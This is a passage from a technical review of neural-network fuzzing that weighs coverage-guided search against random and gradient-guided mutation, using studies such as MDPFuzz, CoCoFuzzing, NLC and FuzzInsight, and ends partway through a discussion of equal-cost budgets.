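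The XMutant experiments tested a digit classifier on 1,977 images with 1,000 iterations each, a film-review classifier on 174 texts with 100 iterations each, and a simulated driving system on 55 roads with 30 iterations each. XMutant exposed up to 125% more failures than random mutation on digits, up to 208% more on reviews and up to 27% more on roads, in half the iteration budget. These are the best results among 24 configurations, and each XMutant iteration takes longer because it has to compute an explanation first. Even so, they are better evidence than the comparisons with DeepHunter that a signal tied to the model's answer beats random mutation.

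Human assessors judged about 90% of the failure-inducing inputs valid and found that about 70% still had their original label. The other 30% are not clear mistakes by the network, but Chen and colleagues report that XMutant did better than the random arm on both counts, so its lead doesn't come from producing more spoiled inputs. They also ran FGSM, DeepXplore and DLFuzz and found that these produced only corrupted images, while XMutant's stayed close to real handwriting. The unnatural images therefore seem to come from changing pixels one by one, rather than from using the model to guide the search.

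The driving test also addresses the objection that some failures give gradient methods nothing to differentiate. Odena and Goodfellow raised this objection about NaNs, although GRIST later got around it by targeting the operation that could fail. In the driving test, a failure means the car leaves the road, and the simulator that computes this outcome from the road's shape supplies no gradient.

Chen and colleagues used an indirect signal instead. They computed a heatmap for each camera frame and bent the road where successive heatmaps changed most, on the theory that shifting attention indicates erratic driving. The gain over random mutation was much smaller than in the other two tasks, and with 55 roads it may reflect only a few extra failures. The objection therefore applies to PGD, which can't run without a differentiable target, but not to every search that uses the model's own signals.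 The driving test didn't include a coverage-guided search, so it is unknown whether coverage would have forced the car off the road any faster.

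## The case that coverage adds little to random mutation

Recording and comparing activations takes time that a fuzzer could spend running more mutants, so coverage guidance has to improve the search enough to make up for that time. In two sets of experiments, one on decision-making models and one on a person detector, fuzzing worked as well or nearly as well when researchers removed the guidance.

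### When an intermediate input is worth keeping

Suppose a mutant of the original seed fails with probability $p$. A search that always returns to that seed needs $1/p$ tries on average to find a failure. Now suppose that a mutant is a useful intermediate input with probability $r$, and that a mutant of this intermediate fails with probability $s$. Going through the intermediate takes $1/r+1/s$ tries, so it is quicker only if

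$$\frac{1}{r}+\frac{1}{s}<\frac{1}{p}$$

If $p$ is one in a million and $r$ and $s$ are one in a thousand, the intermediate cuts the search from a million tries to 2,000. If $p$ is 5% and $r$ and $s$ are 10%, the search takes 20 tries either way, even though mutating the intermediate produces failures twice as often as mutating the seed. A fuzzer could find more failures in a long run by reusing the intermediate, but the extra failures would all descend from one image. The calculation also favors coverage guidance, because it assumes that the fuzzer keeps every useful intermediate and nothing else.

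Image models are often closer to the second case. DeepHunter's unguided run found 390 errors in 2,000 iterations. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) measured how well the network YOLOv3 found people in photographs of crowds. The network's score fell from 43.5% on clean photographs to 25.3% on copies with common kinds of corruption, without any search.

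How often failures occur depends on the mutation, though. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, drew 100,000 random samples close to an MNIST image and found failures in only one of ten digit classifiers. Their own method calculates test inputs. For a neuron and another that it feeds into, it finds the smallest change to an image that switches both on or off without switching any other neuron in the first one's layer. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting pairs of images contained an adversarial example, depending on the classifier.

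So a structural target can lead to failures that random noise misses, at least when the tester can calculate the required change. The comparison is loose, since the two methods may not have changed the images by the same amount. A fuzzer can't calculate the change, so it has to try random mutations and detect which ones help.

### How much neuron coverage leaves to find

Neuron coverage (NC) may saturate too early to guide a fuzzer. Sun and colleagues ran 25 randomly chosen MNIST images through each of the ten classifiers, which had 152 to 378 hidden neurons, and NC reached almost 100%. Odena and Goodfellow cited this result when they rejected NC for TensorFuzz.

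Simple probability makes this result less surprising. If each neuron is active on a fifth of all images, independently of the others, 25 images will activate 99.6% of the neurons. If each is active on a tenth, they will still activate 93%. Sun and colleagues also replaced the black pixels with random values between 0 and 0.1. This probably raised coverage further, because the empty background of a digit would otherwise have contributed nothing.

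If a fuzzer starts with several hundred images, as DeepHunter did, and the NC threshold is 0, those images could cover every neuron before the first mutation. Coverage would then give no guidance.

But coverage criteria, including NC, do not always saturate. On YOLOv3, Pavlitskaya and colleagues measured NC over 4,370 test photographs and found 64.8% with a threshold of 0.25, 56.4% with 0.5 and only 2.6% with 0.75. Ma and colleagues measured neuron boundary coverage (NBC) of only 9.1% on LeNet-4 with 10,000 test digits, which casts doubt on Odena and Goodfellow's objection that a few examples are enough to exhaust NBC too. Testers can usually leave room for coverage to rise by choosing a higher threshold or a finer criterion.

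The harder problem is whether a rise means anything. Pavlitskaya and colleagues also measured NC on altered versions of the test photographs:

| Test images | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.81% | 56.44% | 2.55% |
| Corrupted | 63.66% | 56.10% | 2.49% |
| Adversarial | 69.27% | 57.04% | 3.38% |

The corrupted photographs were much harder for the detector than the clean ones, yet they covered slightly fewer neurons at every threshold, while the adversarial ones covered more. These are totals for whole sets of images, so they don't show how coverage changes from one mutant to the next. Still, selecting for higher neuron coverage on this network would not obviously favor the kind of image that ordinary corruption produces.

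### Policies that make a series of decisions

Failures can be much rarer in policies, which are models that act step by step, such as a network that steers a car, so coverage guidance might help more there. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presents a fuzzer for policies. Each test is a starting situation, such as the positions of all the cars on a simulated road. The policy then acts for a fixed number of steps, and the test fails if there is a crash or a similar accident. In two hours of testing one driving policy with random starting situations, Pang and colleagues found only one that led to a crash.

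MDPFuzz measures coverage over the states that the policy passes through, such as positions and speeds, and never looks at neurons. For a run through the states $s_0,\dots,s_{M-1}$, it estimates how common such a sequence was in earlier tests:

$$d=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{M-2}\frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

Each fraction estimates the density of moving from one state to the next, using two statistical models that MDPFuzz updates as it runs. A low $d$ means the sequence is unlike earlier ones, and MDPFuzz keeps a mutant that didn't crash if its $d$ is below a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.01. Pang and colleagues preferred this to measuring distances between sequences because it is faster. Computing $d$ took a quarter of a second, while comparing one new sequence with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds.

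MDPFuzz also guides its search by reward, the score the environment gives the policy for its behaviour. It keeps a mutant that earned less reward than its parent, even if the states were familiar. It also favours seeds whose reward changes a lot when the starting situation changes slightly. In 12-hour runs, MDPFuzz found 598 crashes across five models.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues examined how much of this success came from coverage. Pang and colleagues had reported that MDPFuzz found more failures than a version that used only the reward. Mazouni and colleagues first reran the original code, then tested a new implementation written from the published algorithm.

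| Experiment | Tasks | Budget | Full version against reward-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 4 | 12 hours | Full version found more |
| Original code, repaired | 4 | 12 hours (24 for driving) | Reward-only version found more on three, full version on driving |
| New implementation | 7 | 5,000 tests | Reward-only version found more on two, about equal on five |

Faults in the original code could explain the first row. The code included the reward-only version for just one task, and that version still calculated coverage without using it. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that Pang and colleagues ran all their comparisons this way. If so, the reward-only version spent much of its 12 hours on an unnecessary calculation.

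A worse fault affected a task in which several agents have to reach landmarks without colliding. The program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so by the end of the run the stored state had become the final one, with the agents already at their goals or in collision. Mazouni and colleagues reproduced the original result with this fault and a related one in place, but the reward-only version did better once both were repaired.

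The reward-only version did better partly because it was faster. On three of the four original tasks, it ran as many tests in under six hours as the full version ran in twelve. The new implementation removed this advantage by giving every method 5,000 tests, however long they took. The reward-only version still found 175% more failures than the full version on aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more on driving. Coverage more than doubled the total running time on every task except driving, where the simulator is slow.

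These two gaps are less certain than they look, because results on the aircraft task varied widely over five runs and the driving task had only three runs. On the driving task, the full version had also done better with the original code. Mazouni and colleagues conclude that the reward-only version systematically outperforms the full one, which is too strong when five of the seven results were near-ties. Still, coverage didn't clearly help on any task in the new implementation, and it took a lot of computation.

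The problem may be this particular measure. $d$ is the product of many densities, each of which can be above or below 1. Over 100 steps, factors of 1.1 give about 14,000, and factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003. Mazouni and colleagues observed that most values of $d$ were either close to zero or extremely large, and raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference. None of the 20 combinations they tried for the other two parameters justified using coverage. They accept that other coverage measures need their own tests.

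### What the reward-only version can and cannot show

The reward-only fuzzer differs from random search because it keeps mutants that bring the policy closer to failure, as measured by the reward. In this respect it resembles a search that follows a classifier's loss. Mazouni and colleagues also ran a random baseline, which drew a fresh starting situation for every test. Both fuzzers found more failures than this baseline on six of the seven tasks. The replication is therefore good evidence that a fuzzer guided by a reward doesn't need this form of coverage as well, but it can't show whether mutation without any feedback would have done as well, because no method in the study worked that way.

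On the seventh task, landing a simulated spacecraft, all three methods found about the same number of failures. The tester controls only the initial force on the craft, a pair of numbers. Mazouni and colleagues tried four million evenly spaced pairs and found that about 0.5% led to failure, with the failures concentrated in certain regions. A random search with 5,000 tests should therefore find about 25 failures. A fuzzer should do well when rare failures lie close together, because mutating an input that almost fails has a good chance of producing one that does.

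Mazouni and colleagues don't explain the tie. One possible reason is that MDPFuzz saves a crashing input but never mutates it, so it can't search near a failure it has already found. Another is that the reward may do little to predict a failure until the craft is about to crash. Whatever the cause, neither the rarity nor the clustering of failures was enough to give guidance an advantage.

In the driving task and the multi-agent task, the random baseline's failures also appeared more spread out than the fuzzers'. This is weak evidence, because Mazouni and colleagues judged the spread from two-dimensional plots, and an input to the driving task has 406 dimensions.

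### Dropping the coverage requirement for a person detector

Pavlitskaya and colleagues removed coverage in a different way. They altered photographs and counted a copy as a failure if the detector's score on it was at most 60% of its score on the original, or 30% in a stricter version. In most runs, but not all, they also required the copy to have higher coverage than the original, measured by NC, NBC, strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), or NBC and SNAC together. They then added the failures to the training data, retrained the detector and measured how much it improved.

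One set of runs used natural changes such as brightness, sharpness and flipping. It started with three rounds of 1,000 photographs, then altered the failures from those rounds again in five more rounds. The other set used an adversarial attack on three rounds of 500 photographs. The table shows the average improvement relative to the detector's original score.

| Changes used to find failures | Test images | With coverage requirement | Without |
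|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Clean | 26.29% | 25.93% |
| Natural | Adversarial | 60.25% | 63.46% |
| Natural | Corrupted | 36.71% | 39.34% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.50% | 67.19% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.93% | 36.38% |

The detector improved more without the coverage requirement in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to show that coverage did harm. Each average without coverage comes from only two retrained detectors. For natural changes and adversarial test images, those two improved by 58% and 69%, so a 3-point gap between the averages could easily be due to chance.

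The experiment also gave coverage a smaller role than it has in most fuzzers. Coverage could only reject failures that the search had already found. It didn't preserve passing mutants that might have led to failures later, which is the main reason for using it. The coverage requirement probably also left fewer images for retraining, so each image could have helped more even though the total improvement was no larger. And because Pavlitskaya and colleagues added the original photographs along with the altered ones, some of the improvement may come from having more training data.

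The result is evidence against the practical claim that failures with higher coverage are more useful for repairing a network. Yang and colleagues also found no significant difference when they compared the two kinds of failure on image classifiers.

### Models that read program code

The best evidence for the other side comes from models that read source code. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested three of these models in *CoCoFuzzing*. NeuralCodeSum uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to describe a piece of code in English. CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC suggest a name for a piece of code. CODE2SEQ uses a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, and CODE2VEC weighs many paths through the code's structure.

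CoCoFuzzing has ten mutations, none of which changes what the code does. For example, it can rename a variable, add and then subtract the same number, or insert a loop that never runs.

1. Apply each of the ten mutations to the current program separately.
2. Run the model on every mutant.
3. Keep the one that activates the most neurons not yet active for this program or its earlier mutants.
4. Save it as a test and repeat from there, up to three times.

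The fuzzer starts a new coverage record for each program, which largely avoids saturation across the corpus. With one shared record, coverage of CODE2SEQ would have had little room to grow, since a single program activates 91% of the model's neurons on average.

The random baseline applies three randomly chosen mutations in succession and saves the result of each. Because each mutation builds on the previous one, this is a fairer comparison than a baseline that always mutates the original program. Both methods started from the same 1,000 programs for each model and produced about 3,000 tests. The table shows the models' scores on those tests, where a lower score means a more successful search. The last column gives the score after one use of the mutation that lowered it most by itself.

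| Model (score) | Original programs | Random | Guided | Worst single mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum (BLEU) | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 | 6.02 |
| CODE2SEQ (F1) | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 | 58.65 |
| CODE2VEC (F1) | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 | 41.04 |

BLEU measures how closely a generated description matches a reference, and F1 measures how well a model predicts the words of the correct name without adding wrong ones. Guided search did better than random search on all three models, and by a wide margin on the two that suggest names.

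Some of this advantage probably comes from the choice of mutation. Five of the ten mutations insert a branch or loop that never runs, and these five activated the most new neurons on every model. They were also the five that lowered the score most on NeuralCodeSum and CODE2SEQ, and they included the four most damaging on CODE2VEC. A search that rewards new neurons will therefore tend to insert dead branches and loops, while the random search spends many of its turns renaming variables, which has almost no effect on CODE2SEQ or CODE2VEC.

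A tester could discover this preference without measuring coverage, by trying each mutation on a sample of programs. On NeuralCodeSum, inserting one unreachable "if" statement did slightly more damage than the guided search. On the other two models, the guided search did more damage than the most damaging single mutation, but most of its tests contained two or three mutations. Wei and colleagues did not run a random baseline restricted to the five insertions, which would show how much coverage contributes beyond picking the right kind of change.

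The guided search also needs many more runs of the model. It tries up to ten mutants for every test it saves, so three tests can take 30 runs, whereas the random baseline checks its three tests in three runs. On CODE2SEQ, the guided tests lowered the score by 22% and the random ones by 11%, so guidance doubled the effect per test but took about ten times as many runs. Someone who only wanted many failing programs could use the same computation to check 30 random mutants of each original.

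Despite these objections, new activations did coincide with larger errors on these models, unlike on the corrupted photographs in the person-detection experiment. Coverage guidance depends most on this association, and CoCoFuzzing found it on a Transformer and a recurrent network as well as on CODE2VEC.

Retraining gave a similar but weaker result. Wei and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 programs, retrained it with added mutants from one of the two searches, and measured its score on unaltered programs. NeuralCodeSum rose from 16.50 to 20.32 with random mutants and 22.30 with guided ones. CODE2VEC rose from 11.54 to 15.13 and 15.48, so random mutation supplied nearly all of the gain. CODE2SEQ rose from 22.98 to only 23.16 with random mutants but to 25.01 with guided ones. Guided mutants gave all three models the higher score, but without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell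 whether a difference as small as CODE2VEC's is due to chance.

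## The case for a better coverage signal

Some researchers accept that neuron counts are a poor guide but still think coverage guidance is sound. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that a higher neuron count has no clear meaning, because activating one more neuron may not make the network reach its decision in a new way. Xie had earlier led the work on DeepHunter, which offers five such counts. *NPC* instead traces the neurons that contribute most to each answer and counts new paths through them. Masking the neurons on these paths changed the network's answers 98.9% of the time on average. Xie and colleagues tested path coverage for judging test sets, while the replacements described below have also guided fuzzers. Those replacements treat a layer's activations as a whole.

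### The spread of a layer's activations

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, point out that the neurons in a layer work on the same features together and that their outputs are continuous. A threshold on each neuron discards most of this information. Their criterion, neural coverage (NLC), which they presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023, measures how widely each layer's outputs vary over the tests so far. If layer $l$ has $m_l$ neurons and $\mathrm{cov}(i,j)$ is the covariance between the outputs of neurons $i$ and $j$,

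$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\mathrm{cov}(i,j)|$$

When $i=j$, the covariance is the variance of a single neuron. The other terms are large when two neurons tend to rise and fall together, or in opposite directions. NLC needs no threshold and has no maximum, so it can't saturate as NC does.

Unlike the share of neurons covered, a variance can fall when a tester adds an input. Yuan and colleagues therefore update NLC only when a new input raises it, and discard inputs that would lower it. For a single neuron whose outputs on $N$ inputs have standard deviation $\sigma$, a new input raises the variance only if its output is more than $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/N}$ from the mean, which is about one standard deviation when $N$ is large.

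So NLC rewards extreme outputs, which are not always new ones. If a neuron has produced 5, −5, 10 and −10, its variance is 62.5. Repeating the input that produced 10 raises the variance to 66, so NLC can count an exact copy as progress. NLC can also miss a new combination of active neurons. It is 0.0052 for the three stored seeds in the three-neuron example. Adding (0.8, 0.9), the first input to activate $h_2$ and $h_3$ together, would lower it to 0.0050, so a fuzzer guided by NLC would discard this input, which TensorFuzz's distance rule keeps.

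Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC's result depends on the order of the inputs. If a neuron outputs 5 and −5 first, then 10 and −10, NLC keeps all four values and ends at 62.5. In the reverse order, it discards the smaller pair and ends at 100. When they shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest result was up to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.4% below on ImageNet. This is a serious fault in a measure of test-set quality, but it matters less in a fuzzer, which has to process inputs in some order anyway. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could still guide test generation.

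They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of NLC in every network they tried, because NLC sums over layers without adjusting for differences in scale. A classifier's last layer produces its class scores, so a fuzzer guided by NLC mostly looks for unusual class scores. This makes it more like a loss-guided search than you would expect from its name.

### NLC against random mutation

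Yuan and colleagues compared NLC with ten other criteria and with random mutation on ResNet50, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each run started from 1,000 test images and lasted 10,000 iterations or six hours. In each iteration, the fuzzer picked a seed and tried up to 50 random mutations, until one raised coverage and stayed within a limit on pixel changes. It added that mutant to the corpus, even if the network misclassified it. The random baseline kept the first mutant every time, so it could also mutate images it had already mutated.

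Yuan and colleagues measured the diversity of the errors by counting the different wrong classes that the network gave. Where two criteria tied, they compared how evenly the errors were spread over the classes, with 1 as the maximum. The table shows selected results. "Kept" is the number of mutants that entered the corpus, and only these could count as failures.

| Guide | CIFAR-10, failures / kept | CIFAR-10, evenness | ImageNet, failures / kept | ImageNet, wrong classes |
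|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 4,730 / 10,000 | 0.75 | 6,448 / 10,000 | 595 |
| NC | 1,063 / 1,817 | 0.94 | 3,309 / 4,157 | 672 |
| KMNC | 0 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 | – |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 5,983 / 9,380 | 0.85 | 7,190 / 10,000 | 711 |
| TensorFuzz's distance | 37 / 52 | 0.92 | 7,902 / 10,000 | 708 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 0.97 | 9,975 / 10,000 | 732 |

NLC found the most failures on both datasets, and they were also the most varied. Kim and colleagues, who criticize other parts of the study, call this experiment properly designed. But the random arm dropped both the coverage check and the limit on pixel changes, so the gap between it and NLC reflects both changes.

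The top-k pattern arm on ImageNet is close to the missing control because it was in effect random search with the pixel limit left on. On this network, 50,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs produced 50,000 different patterns, so the top-k criterion rejects almost no inputs. The top-k arm found errors in 711 classes, compared with 595 for the random arm and 732 for NLC, so most of NLC's lead in variety probably comes from the pixel limit. The limit explains much less of NLC's lead in failures, since NLC found 9,975 and the top-k arm found 7,190. This gap is better evidence for coverage guidance than the comparison with the random arm.

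The gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. The arms kept equal numbers of mutants, but the NLC arm may have run the network up to 50 times for each mutant it kept. Misclassified mutants also stayed in the corpus, so many of the failures behind the 99.75% rate are probably near copies of the same mistakes.

KMNC's zeros are also suspicious. Yuan and colleagues say that random mutations rarely push a neuron into a new section without finer feedback such as gradients. Yet in another part of the same study, which used the same number of sections, noisy copies of 100 test images raised KMNC by 27 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 network. Mutants that raise KMNC can't be that rare, so something in the fuzzing set-up may have put it at a disadvantage.

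### Distance from the training data

Another family of signals rewards inputs that differ from the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, reason that a network is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that a neuron count doesn't show how unfamiliar an input is. They compare the activation vector $a(x)$ with the vectors from the training set $T$, usually only those in the class the network assigns to $x$.

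Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training vectors surround the new one. With $K$ for a bell-shaped function that gives nearby vectors more weight,

$$\mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log\Big(\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i\in T}K\big(a(x)-a(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

Distance-based surprise uses two neighbours. Let $x_a$ be the training input nearest to $x$ in the same class, and $x_b$ the one nearest to $x_a$ in any other class:

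$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

A high value means that $x$ has strayed far from its class relative to the gap between classes. A later variant avoids the search for neighbours by measuring the distance from the class mean $\mu_c$, scaled by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of the class:

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x)=(a(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(a(x)-\mu_c)$$

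Kim and colleagues turn any of these into a coverage measure by dividing the range from zero to a chosen maximum into equal buckets and counting the buckets the tests reach. They need a maximum because an input can be arbitrarily surprising, and a very surprising one may be irrelevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. They used surprise to select inputs for retraining and did not fuzz with it.

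Surprise guided fuzzing poorly when Yuan and colleagues tested the bucket version. On CIFAR-10, likelihood-based surprise kept only 93 mutants, 73 of them failures, and the images looked much less natural than those from random mutation. The distance-based version was too slow to compute for fuzzing.

Latent space class dispersion (LSCD) is simpler. Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, compute the centre $c_i$ of each class from the training data and average the distances of the test inputs from the centre of their true class. For $C$ classes, with $S_i$ for the test inputs in class $i$,

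$$\mathrm{LSCD}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{x\in S_i}\lVert a(x)-c_i\rVert$$

LSCD was tested as a substitute for the mutation score that requires less computation. The mutation score is based on how many deliberately faulty versions of a network a test set can expose. LSCD had a correlation of 0.87 with that score, against about 0.25 for distance-based surprise. This supports using LSCD to judge a finished test set. Guiding a fuzzer is a different task because it requires picking out the passing mutated inputs that are likely to lead to failures.

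### Seven signals in the same fuzzer

Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compared seven criteria for guiding a fuzzer: NC, KMNC, NBC, the three kinds of surprise, and LSCD. They combined each criterion with three rules for choosing seeds and ran all 21 combinations for 15,000 iterations each on MNIST, SVHN, GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The fuzzer, a modified DeepHunter, mutated images with effects such as fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness, with no limit on pixel changes, and removed failing mutants from the corpus.

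For the surprise measures and LSCD, the fuzzer kept a mutant if its score was higher than its parent's, instead of using buckets or averages. The search therefore moves away from the training data step by step, whether or not an earlier mutant has reached the same place. This is closer to following a reward, as in MDPFuzz, than to looking for new behaviour.

Vekariya and colleagues computed these measures from the last layer, so LSCD here depends on the class scores. But it doesn't distinguish a change towards a mistake from a change away from one. Suppose the centre for class A is at scores of (10, −10) and the parent is at (9, −9). A mutant at (4, −4) is closer to a wrong answer, while one at (16, −16) is more confidently right. LSCD rewards both equally because they are the same distance from the centre, whereas the loss would favour only the first.

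The criteria differed most in running time. The table gives the running time on CIFAR-100 and the coverage of the failing images that each guide produced.

| Guide | Time (minutes) | NC reached | KMNC reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 126 | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| NC | 2,406 | 63.1% | 74.9% |
| KMNC | 9,354 | 63.7% | 75.8% |
| Original test images | – | 44.9% | 61.9% |

LSCD took an average of 128 minutes across the four datasets, likelihood-based surprise took 148, and the covariance-based version took 152. NC took nearly nine times as long as LSCD, and KMNC almost 25 times as long. Vekariya and colleagues attribute the difference to tracking every neuron. For KMNC, their fuzzer checks 1,500 sections per neuron.

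Speed probably depends more on the code than on the criterion, though. Yuan and colleagues had rewritten the older criteria as matrix operations, which made them over 100 times faster. Their version of NC processed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 2.3 seconds, while likelihood-based surprise took 37. At that rate, NC could process a million mutants in about four minutes, compared with 40 hours for the whole NC run on CIFAR-100. The networks and hardware differed, but a difference this large, with the order reversed, suggests that a tester should time the implementation before rejecting NC as too slow.

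Coverage was broadly similar whichever criterion guided the search. Guiding with NC gave the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage on all four datasets, which is odd if the feedback was steering the fuzzer. LSCD's small lead may not be real. On SVHN, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, four neuron-based measures rank the guides in exactly the same order, from lowest to highest: NC, KMNC, NBC, likelihood-based surprise, distance-based surprise, LSCD. Either larger sets of failures from the later guides or a coverage counter that wasn't reset between sets would produce this pattern.

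Retraining also gave similar results for every criterion. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with the others. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%. The starting figure is so low because the images were chosen for being ones the network got wrong, and training on foggy and blurred images would probably help with other foggy and blurred images however the fuzzer had chosen them. Accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 percentage points on average. But the seeds were test images, so the networks had trained on altered copies of the images later used to measure their accuracy. The small drop is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on new photographs.

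### Equalized sampling

Vekariya and colleagues started each run with every test image that the network classified correctly, from 7,400 on CIFAR-100 to 24,166 on SVHN. They measured the percentage of these seeds that led to at least one failure. The average was 7.0% with a version of TensorFuzz's rule that chooses among the five newest seeds and one random seed, and 64.6% with DeepHunter's rule, which lowers a seed's priority each time the fuzzer uses it.

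DeepHunter counts the uses of each seed separately, so an original image with many descendants can still take up much of the budget. Equalized sampling counts by original image instead:

1. Take the next seed in the queue.
2. Look up how often the fuzzer has already mutated seeds from the same original image.
3. If the count is at most 100, add one to it and mutate the seed.
4. Otherwise, skip to the next seed and check again.

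This rule used 77.6% of the seeds on average and up to 99.4% on CIFAR-100. Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed the result by only about one percentage point. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that having a limit matters more than its exact value. But the limit may hardly matter, because 15,000 iterations allow only about two uses per original image on CIFAR-100. Taking seeds in queue order may account for most of the effect.

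On SVHN, equalized sampling used 48.8% of the seeds and DeepHunter's rule used 48.1%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN images fail to trigger new coverage. The number of iterations also limits seed use, because 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 images if each iteration mutates one seed.

Seed choice affected retraining much more than the coverage criterion did. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on failing images rose by 84 percentage points with equalized sampling, 77 with DeepHunter's rule and 24 with TensorFuzz's. Accuracy on the original test images rose by 3.4 points with equalized sampling and fell by 42.8 with TensorFuzz's rule. Favouring recent seeds also did badly in DeepHunter's results on LeNet-4. But reusing test images probably exaggerates the benefit, because a rule that draws on 99% of them gives the network altered copies of nearly all the images it will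 later be tested on, while TensorFuzz's rule gives it copies of about a tenth.

Vekariya and colleagues write that coverage is effective only in combination with a suitable seed rule. Their experiment can't show that coverage is effective at all, because all 84 configurations used it. The results would look the same whether all seven signals helped equally or none helped and the mutations and seed rule produced all the failures. The study reports about 1.5 million failures by dataset but not by coverage criterion, so it also doesn't show whether any signal led to more failures than the others. It is useful for choosing among signals once a tester has decided to use one.

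### Better use of the existing signals

Another possibility is that neuron-based criteria are good enough but that random mutation makes poor use of them. Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019), in *DeepSmartFuzzer*, replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that tries many sequences of moves and spends more time on those that have paid off. A move here consists of choosing one of nine regions of the image and then changing its contrast or brightness or blurring it. The reward is the rise in coverage. At each point the search prefers the choice with the highest value of

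$$v+e\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $v$ is the average reward after that choice, $n$ is how often the search has tried it, $N$ is how often the search has been at that point, and $e$ sets how much to favour neglected choices.

Demir and colleagues set each tool to produce about 1,000 inputs, but some ran out of time first. On LeNet-1 with TensorFuzz's distance criterion, tree search added 205 new activation vectors on average, their own implementation of DeepHunter added 29, and TensorFuzz added fewer than one. Tree search's lead was much smaller with KMNC, which rose by 2.9 percentage points with tree search and 2.3 with DeepHunter. Tree search can try up to 200 candidates for each batch of images it keeps, so tools that produced the same number of inputs may not have done the same amount of work.

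These comparisons measured only coverage. On LeNet-1, about 18% of the inputs from Demir and colleagues' own tool were failures with KMNC or the distance criterion, and 6% with NBC or SNAC, but they give no failure rates for DeepHunter or TensorFuzz. Their method also needs coverage to rise often enough to reward some moves. With NC on LeNet-1, no tool raised coverage, and Demir and colleagues note that without any reward their search behaves much like a random one.

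Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, used an evolutionary search to raise KMNC, NBC and SNAC together, because pushing neurons beyond their training range can reduce coverage within it. They report that coverage rose by about 12% on VGG-16 and 40% on the LeNet networks, and that the new tests include images that fool the model, but their main figures are for coverage.

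Two more recent approaches are based on what particular neurons do. Huang and colleagues describe important neurons in words and use those descriptions to guide a fuzzer called NSGen, which they evaluated by the number of failures it triggered and by coverage-based comparisons. Hongjing Guo and colleagues (2026) target "suspicious" neurons in *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models through Suspicious Neuron Awareness*. Their stated aim is to improve the model, so their method should be judged by how well the model performs after retraining, which coverage doesn't measure.

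## What a fair comparison at equal cost requires

A study can give each method the same number of iterations, the same number of network runs, or the same amount of time. Guided and gradient-based searches do more work per input than random search, so this choice can decide which method wins.

### Three budgets, three winners

The table shows the failures that three methods find, using invented but plausible figures and assuming that one forward or backward pass through the network takes a millisecond. Random search makes one mutant per iteration, and 5% of its mutants fail. Coverage-guided search also makes one mutant per iteration, and 10% fail, but recording and comparing the activations takes another four milliseconds. A ten-step gradient attack needs 21 passes per image and succeeds 95% of the time.

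| Budget | Random | Coverage-guided | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 iterations | 50 | 100 | 950 |
| 21,000 passes | 1,050 | 2,100 | 950 |
| 21 seconds | 1,050 | 420 | 950 |

The gradient attack wins on iterations, coverage guidance on passes and random search on time.

Experiments on neural network fuzzers have used all of these budgets or similar ones. Xie and colleagues gave DeepHunter and random testing the same number of iterations. Odena and Goodfellow used equal mutations for the quantized classifier and equal time for the language model. Time is the closest measure of what a tester spends, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. The number of passes is easier to reproduce, but it leaves out the work of tracking coverage, which is the overhead in dispute. A study should therefore fix the time and also report the number of passes.

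### The break-even rule

Let $f_g$ and $f_r$ be the failures per input that guided and random search find, and let $c_g$ and $c_r$ be the time each spends per input. In time $T$, guided search tries $T/c_g$ inputs and finds $Tf_g/c_g$ failures. It therefore beats random search only if

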